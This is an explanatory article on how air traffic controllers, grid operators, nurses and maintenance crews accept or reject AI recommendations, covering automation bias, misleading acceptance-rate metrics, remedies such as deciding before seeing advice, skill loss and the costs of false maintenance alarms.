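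Cocchioni and colleagues go further and conclude that a system doesn't need to explain itself as long as it does the right thing. In these trials, though, the "right thing" largely meant what the controller would have done. Familiar advice can still be wrong, and Westin's thesis warns that personalised systems can influence acceptance and trust regardless of how reliable they are. In a 2015 paper, Westin and colleagues propose introducing a new tool with advice that closely matches its users' habits and gradually moving towards better solutions once they trust it. That might overcome early resistance, but users would also be less inclined to question the advice just as it became less familiar.

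### What experts and students say about explanations

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) studied how experience changes people's reactions to explained advice. They recruited 11 experts and 10 students near the end of their training at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. The experts had 15 years of operational experience on average, and most were now instructors. An algorithm proposed solutions to conflicts between aircraft, which were presented on two displays. The plain display showed the proposed routes and the instructions to give. The explained display also coloured the airspace green where an aircraft could safely change course and red where it could not.

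The display with explanations slightly reduced mental workload, measured by electrodes on the scalp, and made participants more willing to use the tool. Students were considerably more willing than experts to use it with either display, and they expected it to improve their performance more.

In interviews, however, the experts favoured the plain display. They worried that the coloured areas would clutter the screen and hide important information. They were hesitant about AI-generated solutions in general because they feared losing time, lacking control and being "out of the loop". They also wanted more explanation before they would trust the tool. This seems to conflict with their preference for the plain display, but they may have had different situations in mind, since participants suggested detailed explanations for training and planning and simple ones for live traffic.

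The study did not measure how quickly or accurately the participants resolved conflicts, so it is not known whether the experts' reluctance would have made them safer or less safe. The participants thought AI support was more promising for conflicts involving several aircraft than for simple conflicts between two. The Shannon, Swedish and MAHALO experiments all built their advice around conflicts between two aircraft. Controllers might be more receptive to advice on problems they find hard.

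### Which reasons are good grounds

The strongest ground for rejecting a recommendation is that it doesn't take local knowledge into account. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen constraints that grid companies have to consider before they change a network's layout. Optimisation software can directly account for four, including current and voltage limits and planned outages. The other ten include short-circuit currents, the order in which switches have to operate, staff availability and the procedure for restarting the grid after a blackout. An operator is right to reject a plan because no crew is available, even if the power flows are correct. The pilots who avoided Hanover because of the traffic there had the same kind of reason. Local knowledge can also be out of date, so it helps if the operator states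 the objection and someone else can check it.

Preferring a different strategy is a weaker reason to reject a recommendation, because it isn't a criticism of the advice. Acting on that preference is safe if the person's own solution is as safe as the software's and there is time to carry it out, but the organisation loses whatever the software's solution would have gained, such as a shorter route. Some apparent preferences reflect a goal that the software's developers left out. The experts in Toulouse said that they try to balance the penalties across several flights. The algorithm scored its solutions by the duration of any conflicts, the length of the routes and the number of turns, so it had no measure of how evenly it shared out the delay.

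Whether the time a tool takes justifies ignoring it depends on the deadline. An operator who has two minutes left and already knows a workable solution is right to ignore a tool that takes three minutes to read. A day ahead, reading time is a poor reason to ignore the tool, because slow advice can still lead to a better solution, as ACAT's once did.

Loss of control is a reasonable objection to how an organisation uses a tool, because the operator has to answer for the result, but it has no bearing on whether a particular recommendation is correct. Cocchioni and colleagues make this point about responsibility without authority, and report that controllers generally liked being able to nudge or reject the advice. Some of the worry about control may also be fear of blame if the advice is wrong.

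Distrust of a tool is justified when it is based on the tool's record. Some distrust is reasonable, for example, if a maintenance system has raised many false alarms. Distrusting a tool just because it is a machine is poorly justified, but there are only faint signs of this in the experiments. People who have had little training with a new tool have no record by which to judge it. Participants in Toulouse gave insufficient training as one of the main reasons for their limited trust.

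### A control room that hardly used its tool

Lost time and distrust can also keep people from opening a tool at all, as happened at Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid. Its operators have to keep electricity generation and consumption in balance. When a forecast is wrong or a power plant changes its output, they activate control energy, which is extra or reduced generation available at short notice. They have to estimate how large the imbalance will be and choose the cheapest market in time. According to Swissgrid's project page *Optimizer Autopilot*, operators had hardly any time for this analysis on a busy shift.

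Swissgrid's AI tool, the Optimizer, at first only made recommendations. According to Swissgrid, the control room team was sceptical. They had been activating control energy for decades and asked "why should a machine suddenly be able to do it better?" They hardly used the tool, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid then brought in a team of interns, who helped increase usage, and the project team and management agreed to aim for the highest possible usage rate. Between January and May 2025, they introduced an autopilot version that decides how much control energy the grid needs and activates it without waiting for the operator.

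When the software only made recommendations, operators could compare each one with other information before spending any money. For example, an operator who knew that a power plant was about to return to service could ignore a recommendation to buy more energy. Now the software acts first, and operators keep an overview and regularly check and categorise its results. Unless an operator is watching and steps in, the software may not receive the information about the plant until after it has bought the energy.

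Someone who reviews a hundred past activations can notice that the software always buys too much on windy evenings, which would be hard to see from a single decision. Later review also suits control energy better than many other control-room tasks, because the decisions are frequent and similar, and the company soon learns what they cost. Reconfiguring a substation is less suited to it, because a mistake could endanger a maintenance crew before anyone reviews it.

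The autopilot removed the work that had put operators off, but it didn't necessarily resolve their doubts. Swissgrid's account contains no usage figures and doesn't explain how often operators disagreed with the Optimizer, whether they were right, or how a check of past results leads to a change in the software.

The evidence of success also comes from the company. Swissgrid credits the autopilot with saving tens of millions of francs. Its procurement costs, excluding some items such as the power reserve, fell from CHF 684.5 million in 2024 to CHF 462.6 million in 2025. Swissgrid (2026) attributes the fall mainly to better procurement processes and the autopilot together, so the autopilot's own share is unclear. In a January 2026 press release, Swissgrid (2026) also reports that activations of secondary control energy fell by 22% between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of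 2025. It says the AI was only part of the reason, and solar forecasts improved over the same period. Some of the drop may also be a shift from one kind of control energy to another, because the autopilot uses a slower reserve first and keeps the fast, automatic one for critical situations.

### Usage targets and the tracking of overrides

A company that has paid for a tool nobody opens may want to set a usage target. This can help if the problem is non-use, since operators can't judge advice they never see. But a usage rate measures only how often people use the tool. Swissgrid doesn't explain whether its interns operated the Optimizer themselves or helped the operators do so. If the interns ran it, a higher usage rate would be weak evidence that the operators had come to trust it.

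Acceptance targets are risky because the easiest way to meet them is to stop objecting. The controllers at Shannon rejected a quarter of their own solutions, so even a tool that imitated its users perfectly might never reach 100% acceptance without pressure on them to agree. The experienced Swedish controllers accepted 95% of the advice, but there was some disagreement that a manager would have missed by looking only at the acceptance rate, which made the trial look like a great success.

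Overrides are worth recording, since a company can't learn from objections it doesn't know about, but users may object to the record depending on who sees it and what they do with it. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review describes five years of research on 15 AI tools at Duke Health, an American hospital system. The users were clinicians rather than engineers, but their complaints resemble those from control rooms. The managers of an intensive care unit had asked for a tool to help emergency doctors identify heart attack patients who didn't need intensive care. The emergency doctors had to enter data outside their normal workflow, but the intensive care unit got most of the benefit. Managers and intensive care staff could also see the tool's recommendations and whether the doctor had followed them. The doctors resented being second-guessed by people who had not seen the patient, and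 the launch failed within three weeks.

Duke handled some later tools differently. For a tool that identified patients with low-risk blood clots in the lung, the developers asked emergency doctors what made these cases difficult. The doctors said it was arranging follow-up care, so the team worked on that too. The hospital also began to measure how well doctors identified and treated these patients. This is a better target than how often doctors use the tool, because doctors aren't penalized for correctly overriding it.

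For a kidney disease tool, Duke created a post for a clinician to check each alert against the patient's records before passing it to the patient's doctor. Like Swissgrid, Duke gave some of the extra work to someone else, but this person had the expertise to stop a bad alert. With a sepsis tool, the project team left diagnosis and treatment orders to the emergency doctors and asked the people behind the hospital's existing tool to help design the test of the new one. According to the article, users who choose what to test will pick the hardest parts of their work. This is inconvenient for developers, but those parts are also where a tool is most likely to lack local knowledge.

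### Sending the objection back to the tool

With most tools, including GridOptions, the process ends when the operator rejects a recommendation. Gardner and colleagues have built a prototype for the German grid that lets the operator rework part of a plan. The operator can confirm, edit or forbid a switching action, or add a new one, and then run the optimisation again. The software keeps confirmed actions fixed and leaves out forbidden ones. It reuses most of its earlier calculations, so the new run takes less time.

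Researchers demonstrated grid-optimisation software on a 120-node test grid, modelled on the German grid as they expect it to look in 2037. For a twelve-hour period in December, the software first produced a plan with 76 switching actions, which kept alternating between two network layouts from the sixth hour onwards. Grid operators would probably have rejected the plan because of the work involved in checking and carrying it out. The researchers doubted that conditions on the grid were changing so much from hour to hour, so they fixed each layout in turn for the last seven hours and ran the optimisation again. Neither run made the result more than 0.5% worse.

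The researchers kept the better of the two layouts, simplified the early hours and changed one substation by hand. The final plan had ten switching actions instead of 76, and its overall score, which mainly reflects cost, was only 0.2% worse than the original. It also used a layout that the software had not previously evaluated. The objection was specific enough to test, and the test showed that the 66 extra actions had barely improved the score. The developers would have learned only that someone disliked the plan if it had been rejected without a reason. Meeting another objection might be expensive, and the operator could then decide whether it was worth the money.

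If an air traffic controller repeatedly changes a recommended heading to leave nine miles between aircraft instead of seven, developers can see what the controller wanted, which a click on "reject" would not show. They would still have to find out why, because the larger margin might reflect a real hazard in that sector or just a habit. A tool trained on every correction would gradually reproduce its users' mistakes along with their knowledge.

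No one has yet observed grid operators using the German prototype in their daily work. The prototype doesn't display short-circuit currents or the power flows after the most serious single failure, so an operator who edited a layout would have to check both elsewhere before using the layout.

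## When wrong advice is accepted

Accepting bad advice can do far more harm than rejecting sound advice, which usually wastes time or money. It is also harder to notice because nobody has objected. One common cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without adequate checking, or to miss problems it doesn't flag. Someone who acts on wrong advice, for example by shutting down a healthy pump that the software reported as faulty, makes what researchers call a commission error. Failing to act because the software raised no alarm is an omission error.

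### How automation bias works

An engineer who already has an answer tends to search less for others. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper on reviewing nuclear safety evidence, Stein (2026) calls this "hypothesis narrowing". If a tool identifies a stuck valve as the cause of low tank pressure, the engineer may inspect the valve and never check the gas supply.

The output can also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Suppose a maintenance model gives a transformer a 5% chance of failing this month. An engineer who would have estimated 40% from the oil tests alone might settle on 15% and believe they have corrected the model's estimate.

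When an aid has a good record, checking it seems pointless. Someone who checks every output of an aid that is 95% accurate will find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20, and may start to use that time for something else. Stein calls this learned carelessness, and warns that the worst failures may come after people have stopped checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the work of Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), who explained automation bias by how people divide their limited attention. On that view, a busy operator is likely to neglect whatever has been most reliable so far.

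People who trust an aid also tend to assume that nothing is wrong when it raises no alert. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes early experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed 55% of the events it failed to flag and followed almost all of its wrong instructions. Omissions are especially hard to spot in documents, since an AI-drafted hazard analysis can be correct in every line and still leave out a hazard.

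Professional training and good intentions only partly protect people from accepting wrong advice. Stein describes simulator studies in which pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, after saying they would not do so. In 2003, crews of the American Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, after the system wrongly classified the aircraft as threats. Stein cites an analysis that attributed the errors to unwarranted trust in the classifications, and that trust to training and organisational culture as well as the crews. Adding a second person may not help much either, since teams in experiments were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag.

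### The Ohio State experiment

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, tested how people respond to a wrong prediction when they can also see the evidence against it. Their participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated, from 0 to 10, how concerned they were that the patient would soon need emergency care.

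Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the study's four conditions. Participants always saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. They had no AI help in one condition, and in the other three they also saw a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both. Participants performed well if they showed high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the rest.

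In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct. When the predictions were most misleading, participants did 96% to 120% worse than without AI.

Performance can fall by more than 100% because it is measured by how well people told the two groups of patients apart. In an invented example, people without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a gap of three points. A 100% fall would close that gap, and a 120% fall would reverse it, leaving them 0.6 points more concerned about the patients who were not in danger.

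Working on their own, participants easily handled some of the cases that the software got wrong. The annotations did not stop the wrong predictions from misleading them, even when the highlighted data contradicted the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "roundly overwhelmed" whatever effect the annotations had. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, so the researchers do not attribute the results to a lack of effort.

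None of the participants was an engineer, but the task resembles monitoring a plant. A maintenance engineer checking vibration data beside a failure probability also has to read several trends next to one prominent number. Anchoring and limited attention are not specific to nursing, and the pilots and missile crews made comparable errors, so a prominent wrong prediction will probably worsen engineers' judgement too.

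The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Stein reports that experts are generally less vulnerable than novices, though not immune. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study in teaching, tutors were wrong 66% of the time when an AI gave a wrong label, compared with 75.5% for lay people. The Ohio State participants also worked from a fixed set of data and gave a rating, whereas an engineer can often run a simulation, send someone to look or call a colleague.

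However, these extra checks help only if the engineer suspects that something is wrong, which the participants found difficult. Experience may not solve this. The researchers write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, although the study included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to settle the question. Some engineers may also have fewer independent clues in future. According to the American Nuclear Society article *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, operators of new reactor designs will have few physical signs of trouble and will depend entirely on their displays.

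### Experiments in simulated control rooms

In a study closer to engineering work, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 people run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Everyone had written procedures on screen. One group also had an AI panel that showed the cause of a fault, sometimes before the alarm, and gave the steps to take and the exact control setting.

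The group with AI reacted and recovered faster, set the controls more accurately and reported a lighter workload. But the plant ended up in nearly the same condition in both groups. The AI group also scored lower on situational awareness, meaning their understanding of what was happening in the plant. (The paper's abstract reports an increase in situational awareness, but its comparison of the two groups reports the opposite.)

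Participants with AI opened fewer of the screens that show individual parts of the plant. The advice may have spared them unnecessary searching, or they may have checked less. Eye tracking showed that some participants looked only at the AI's procedure, while others compared it with the written one. The experiment cannot show which habit was safer, because Abbas and colleagues counted departures from the AI's settings as errors, which would give a perfect score to someone who followed the advice blindly.

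In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) report a larger comparison on the same simulator. They divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups. The first had basic equipment, the second also had a system that filtered out less important alarms, the third had on-screen procedures as well, and the fourth had all of this plus AI advice. The last two groups had the same equipment as those in the study by Abbas and colleagues, so the two papers probably share participants and are not independent evidence.

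With AI advice, people reacted to the two simpler faults and recovered from them faster, and they had fewer alarms to deal with. One of these faults also did less harm to the plant. In the third scenario, the reactor was at risk of overheating and alarms flooded the screen. The only significant difference there was that people with AI acknowledged more alarms. Filtering the alarms did significantly reduce the error rate in that scenario. Each group had just over 20 people, so a moderate benefit from the AI could have gone undetected. But a tool that helps mainly with simple faults is of limited use in an emergency, and Amazu and colleagues warn against over-relying on it.

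People's trust in automation before they start work also matters. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in which participants followed emergency procedures in a simulated nuclear plant. The experiments covered management by consent and management by exception, in which the automation goes ahead unless someone stops it. Management by exception sped up some responses but did not consistently reduce workload, and increased it in some scenarios. How much participants trusted automation before the task predicted how they used it. Two operators with the same tool and training may therefore check it to very different degrees.

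Neither the two formaldehyde papers nor the GridOptions evaluation tested wrong advice. Stein notes that direct evidence from AI-assisted nuclear safety reviews is also limited, because the tools are still new. The best measurements of how wrong advice affects people still come from medicine and aviation.

### What an acceptance rate can hide

A company can easily count how often its engineers accept a tool's advice. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, 95 right and 5 wrong. Engineers A and B each reject 2% of the right advice, but A accepts 80% of the wrong advice and B accepts 20%. Engineer C rejects 5% of the right advice and accepts 80% of the wrong advice.

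| Engineer | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.1 of 95 | 4 of 5 | 97.1% |
| B | 93.1 of 95 | 1 of 5 | 94.1% |
| C | 90.25 of 95 | 4 of 5 | 94.25% |

A and C each accepted four times as many wrong recommendations as B. A manager who saw only the acceptance rates might miss this and think that A works best with the tool and that B and C are about equally careful.

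The acceptance rate becomes less informative about safety as the AI improves. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *a* the share of right ones that the engineer accepts, and *w* the share of wrong ones that the engineer accepts. The acceptance rate is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*w*, but the share of all recommendations that are both wrong and accepted is only (1 − *p*)*w*. If the AI is right 95% of the time, catching every error instead of none lowers the acceptance rate by just five percentage points. If it is right 99% of the time, the difference is one point.

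*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test has to measure how well people catch errors together with how well they leave correct output alone. Counting only the errors that get through would give a perfect score to an engineer who rejected everything. To measure both, a company has to find out which recommendations were wrong, including those its engineers accepted. If it reviewed only A's rejections, it would find one of the five wrong recommendations and miss the four that A accepted.

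Average performance can be just as misleading. The midpoints of the Ohio State results are a gain of 60% with the best predictions and a loss of 108% with the worst. If 95 predictions in 100 were of the best kind and five of the worst, performance would rise by about 52% on average, even though people would probably have been safer without the tool in five of the 100 cases.

### Which remedies help, and what they cost

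Explanations have done little to stop people from following wrong advice. Stein reports a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states, in which accurate AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* summarises an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong.

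Explanations can help if they make the advice easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem. In the TenneT case, showing declared and measured output side by side would have exposed the undeclared 70 megawatts in seconds. An explanation of how the software ranked its plans would have taken longer to read and would not have revealed the error.

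The effort of correcting a mistake also affects whether people accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. An engineer who can accept a plan with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it has the same incentive to accept a wrong plan.

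A confidence display takes almost no time to read, but it is useful only if it shows low confidence when the AI is wrong. Software that relies on an outdated forecast may show high confidence in wrong advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports interviews about a prototype that showed users how uncertain its advice was. Several participants said explanations increased their trust, and one was not sceptical of the system at all. More trust is an improvement only if the advice is reliable, and the interviews cannot show whether the participants would have noticed a bad schedule.

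In the formaldehyde simulator, one model calculated an exact control setting and another calculated a range. If the exact setting fell outside the range, the participant saw only the range. The simulator did not use percentages. This design at least stops the software from displaying a precise number when its models disagree. But the experiment did not compare this display with an ordinary one, so its effect on how people check the advice is unknown.

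A forced pause gives people time to think but no particular reason to use it. Stein's analysis of slow decisions suggests that even reviewers who have months can get used to accepting an AI's output, and that the extra time protects them only if they keep reasoning independently. A 30-second pause for each of 40 recommendations would also take 20 minutes of a shift, and an air traffic controller with 15 seconds to respond cannot pause at all.

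Asking people to decide before they see the advice has better support. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy and the general public first made their own identification, and some then received AI advice that contradicted it. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to follow incorrect advice. Committing to an answer may therefore protect people from bad advice partly by making them reluctant to change their answers, which would also lead them to reject some good advice. The experiment did not set out to test this. The protection is also incomplete. In clinical studies that Stein reviews, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after seeing automated advice.

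Deciding first takes a lot of time, because people have to do the work that the software was supposed to save. If an independent assessment takes ten minutes, 100 of them take almost 17 hours. If this made engineer A as careful as engineer B, it would stop three more wrong recommendations, with more than five hours of work for each one. That is too much if a wrong recommendation leads to an unnecessary inspection, but worthwhile if it could black out a city. It makes sense to reserve this remedy for decisions that are dangerous or hard to reverse, and to make quick checks easier for the rest.

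Training happens outside shifts, so it does not slow urgent decisions. According to Stein, aviation training reduces automation bias more when trainees experience deliberate failures than when instructors only warn them, though it doesn't eliminate the bias. A warning about the software's limits had little effect on the pilots who diverted to Hanover.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research in which people who understood an AI's strengths and weaknesses did better with it, even though the AI was no more accurate. Training should therefore cover how the particular tool tends to fail. Grid operators might practise with a forecast based on outdated data, or with a plan that relieves a line but causes a voltage problem. They would probably need new exercises after a major update, since the new version may fail differently.

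Most of what researchers know about reliance on AI comes from studies of people with no professional experience of the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that 20 of 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (Jacomuzzi, Alioto and Magni, 2026) examined ten reviews of the field. Six were about healthcare, none was a systematic review, and together they included little analysis of how well remedies had worked. An engineering company that adopts one of these remedies would have to test it on its own staff.

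### Loss of skill

An engineer who relies on a tool for years may lose the ability to notice its mistakes. Most experiments are not designed to detect this. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using it.

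A proposed measure called the skilling effect would compare the unaided decisions of people whose AI tool has just been taken away with those of people who never had it. If engineers who never had AI diagnose 80% of faults correctly, and engineers who have just lost it after a year diagnose 70%, the skilling effect is minus ten percentage points. A positive result would mean that people had learned something from using the tool.

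Wang and Baiocchi distinguish this from habituation, which is the difference between how well people do with a tool the first time and after many uses. An engineer may still be able to diagnose a fault by hand but check the software less each month. Practising manual diagnosis would not necessarily correct that.

One measurement of lost or missing skill comes from a Wharton study described in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*. Students who used generative AI did better during practice, but 17% worse in exams without it than students who had never used it. The figure does not transfer to experienced engineers, because the students were learning something new and these engineers have to keep up a skill they already have. It may be more relevant to junior staff, who could start their careers with the AI already in place.

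Stein predicts, without measurements, that nuclear reviewers will lose fluency in manual review if software takes over the routine checks. He recommends regular exercises in which staff do the review by hand. These exercises could also measure any loss of fluency, if the organisation records how well its staff perform before it introduces the tool.

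## How maintenance engineers handle predicted failures

Predictive maintenance uses equipment data to estimate when a machine will fail, so that crews can repair it first. The older methods are to wait for a breakdown or to service everything at fixed intervals. Predictive maintenance software usually recommends inspecting a machine. This can be good advice even if the predicted fault is probably not there, because an unnecessary inspection costs much less than a breakdown. Crews can therefore spend a lot of time on false alarms, and they don't always think this time is well spent.

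### From the sensor to the repair

A railway switch guides a train onto one track or another by moving a pair of rails called blades. Dirt gradually collects in the lubricant and can make the blades stick. *When to Care* (Röhl, 2023) describes a diagnostic system at Swiss Federal Railways that compared the electric current in a switch with a reference value. A higher current suggested that the blades were moving against resistance. Developers hoped to add weather data and machine learning so the system could estimate how many more days a switch would work.

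The engineers who choose the reference value can dismiss a fault without seeing it, because a reading below that value produces no alert. They know how the current generally behaves, but not whether a crew recently cleaned a particular switch. Factories and mills filter readings in the same way. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) studies the process industry in northern Sweden, where sensors record far more than anyone could examine. Analysts there set alarm rules for each monitored component and look only at the readings those rules flag.

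An alert then goes to a person who decides whether it is genuine. On British railways this is a technician in a maintenance control room. For *Modelling decision-making within rail maintenance control rooms*, Dadashi, Golightly and Sharples (2020) spent four hours in each of three control rooms and interviewed two technicians from each. The six technicians averaged 22 years in the railway industry. They described 24 recent faults that they had found challenging, and false alarms were among the most common kinds they chose.

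In one case, a signaller in the same room as the technician said he had "lost detection" of a switch, meaning the signalling system could no longer confirm its position. An attempt to control the switch manually failed, so the technician accepted the fault as genuine. The technician then checked the voltage and current, considered the weather, compared the evidence with earlier failures and sent out a team. By then the technician had a good idea of what was wrong, but the researchers questioned in their notes whether the team was ever told.

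Technicians at this desk can dismiss an alert as false. They know the location's history but cannot see the equipment. In the two local control rooms, technicians relied on that history to judge whether an alarm was genuine. Those in the national control centre had more monitoring equipment and trusted it more. Dadashi and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the equipment there was maintained more regularly and its alarm thresholds were more up to date. Each room had only two technicians, so some of the difference may have been between individuals.

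Once someone accepts an alert, it becomes a work order. A planner decides when to send a crew, which parts the crew needs and whether to combine the job with others nearby. The planner knows what other work is waiting, and can postpone a job so often that it is effectively dismissed. At Swiss Federal Railways, software did part of the planner's work by sending the crew a ticket with a priority from one (urgent) to four.

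A crew may be able to inspect a switch and close the ticket but still be unable to tell whether the alert was right. Röhl accompanied technicians in 2017 for a multi-sited ethnography, a study that follows its subject from place to place. One morning a crew left Zurich's central station to service a switch in the suburb of Thalwil, which had a priority of four. On the way, they had to return to the station for an urgent ticket. When they reached Thalwil, the system no longer reported an error. They cleaned and oiled the switch anyway, reasoning that it couldn't hurt.

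A veteran technician, whom Röhl calls Harry, told them later that a crew had serviced the same switch a few days earlier. Harry suspected that the servicing had caused the error message, but had only the timing as evidence. The alert could also have been false from the start, or the fault could have been intermittent.

This uncertainty also affects the feedback, the last step in the chain. If the crew records only that it cleaned and oiled the switch, the developers can't tell whether the work prevented a failure or was done on a healthy switch for the second time in a week. They may later train a model on that record.

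### Why a probable false alarm can be worth a visit

Suppose a railway has 1,000 switches and ten are about to fail. The model finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Only nine of the roughly 59 alerts, about 15%, are real. The model can be right about 95% of healthy switches and still be wrong in most of its alerts because healthy switches far outnumber failing ones, which statisticians call the base-rate effect.

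If a visit costs €500 and a failure costs €20,000, a visit is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 500 ÷ 20,000, or 2.5%. The average alert has a chance of failure six times that threshold. The table compares several policies, assuming that a visit always prevents the failure.

| Policy | Visits | Failures prevented | Cost of visits and checks | Cost of remaining failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
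| Ignore the alerts | 0 | 0 | €0 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Visit every switch | 1,000 | 10 | €500,000 | €0 | €500,000 |
| Visit every alert | 58 | 9 | €29,000 | €20,000 | €49,000 |
| Visit half the alerts at random | 29 | 4.5 | €15,000 | €110,000 | €125,000 |
| Check each alert remotely, then visit | 18 | 8 | €12,000 | €40,000 | €52,000 |

In the last row, a technician checks each alert from the control room, at €50 per check. This removes 80% of the false alerts but also one of the nine real ones. Crews make 40 fewer visits, and almost half of the remaining visits are useful. The total cost is still slightly higher than if crews had visited every alert, because the cost of the missed failure cancels out the roughly €20,000 saved on visits, and the remote checks add almost €3,000.

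The 2.5% threshold depends on assumptions that a real railway would have to check. If a visit prevents only half of the failures it targets, the threshold doubles to 5%. A false alarm may also cost much more than the crew's time. Dadashi and colleagues note that it can lead to an unnecessary speed restriction or a stopped train. If that brought the cost of a visit to €4,000, the threshold would be 20% and the average alert would no longer justify a visit. The calculation also leaves out the danger to the crew, who often work on the track while trains are running.

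### What planners and crews see

A planner looking at the totals sees nine prevented failures for €29,000, but the crews see about 50 healthy switches. They may not recognize the nine successes either, because a switch that someone cleans in time doesn't fail. If 15% of alerts are real and each is independent of the others, a crew has about a one in five chance of making ten visits in a row without finding a fault. Crews could understandably conclude that the system doesn't work.

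People who receive many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. Löwenmark and colleagues report that analysts consider fewer than 20% of alarms from condition-monitoring systems informative. The systems detect faults well but raise many false alarms, some caused by a bad cable or sensor. The analysts Löwenmark and colleagues interviewed, at two large process companies and an equipment supplier, wanted fewer false alarms and better estimates of how serious each fault was.

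Alarm fatigue can reverse the result in the table, because visiting every alert is cheapest only if crews do visit every one. If they skip even one in 50 when they receive all 58 alerts, but none when a remote check cuts the number to 18, the remote check becomes the cheaper policy. It can therefore be worth missing an occasional fault at the triage desk to keep the crews' trust.

Crews can also choose which warnings to inspect. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a German car manufacturer that introduced predictive maintenance in a chassis division with about 1,500 employees. A plant operator had to inspect the equipment after every warning, and early tests produced many false warnings. Operators often coped by pooling the warnings and deciding which were urgent. This works if they can tell which warnings matter, but skipping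 half of them at random is expensive, as the table shows.

The managers feared instead that employees might change the warning thresholds to reduce their own maintenance work, and considered allowing only a few "key users" to adjust the system. But the operators pointed out that a supervisor responsible for a whole series of workstations would lack the experience of looking after one every day. Both concerns are reasonable. A changed threshold looks the same in the software whether the operator was avoiding work or had noticed that a sensor was too sensitive. The company would need to know why the operator changed it and what happened to the equipment afterwards.

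At Swiss Federal Railways, the way the company measured performance also influenced which jobs technicians did first. Software added up the minutes of delay from each disruption and assigned them to the department that maintained the broken part. Technicians had to write a report if a disruption caused 250 minutes of delay or more. Röhl found that they gave priority to faults that delayed trains, and that the system did not reward careful long-term maintenance. A predicted failure has not delayed anyone yet, so such a system gives technicians less reason to deal with it first.

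Technicians also disliked no longer deciding when a switch needed maintenance. The diagnostic system sent them out long before they would have gone themselves, and only its developers could see how it worked. According to Röhl, some technicians no longer felt accountable for the problems it reported. Harry would have preferred the company to spend the money on more staff. Röhl's study doesn't show whether he was right, because it didn't compare how often switches failed with and without the system.

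It therefore matters who has the authority to decide on maintenance. *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0*, a review of earlier research, notes that decision-makers often refuse advice from predictive systems. *Behavioral Maintenance Management* (van Oudenhoven, 2025) lists four things that the review and follow-up interviews with experts found helpful: trust between the decision-maker and the model or its maker, control over the decision, enough mental capacity to deal with it, and giving the decision to the right people in the organisation. Another part of this Dutch project compares a private company where only planners schedule maintenance with a public one where technicians can do so too. This comparison is directly relevant to the conflict, although a difference between two companies could have many other causes.

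Air traffic controllers reject safe advice partly because they prefer their own solutions. Maintenance crews may have another reason to reject advice, since they do the extra work while passengers or the production department get much of the benefit. Telling a crew what a failure costs and that one alert in six or seven is real would at least stop them from judging the system by whether the last visit found a fault.

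### Keeping the organisation in the loop

Herrmann and a colleague argue that AI systems need more than the "human in the loop" that people often call for, because a person who receives an alert depends on many other people when acting on it. Someone has to decide who may reject the alert, who orders the parts and who can change the software. The two researchers call this keeping the organisation in the loop, and they based their argument on two car-industry cases from 2016 and 2017.

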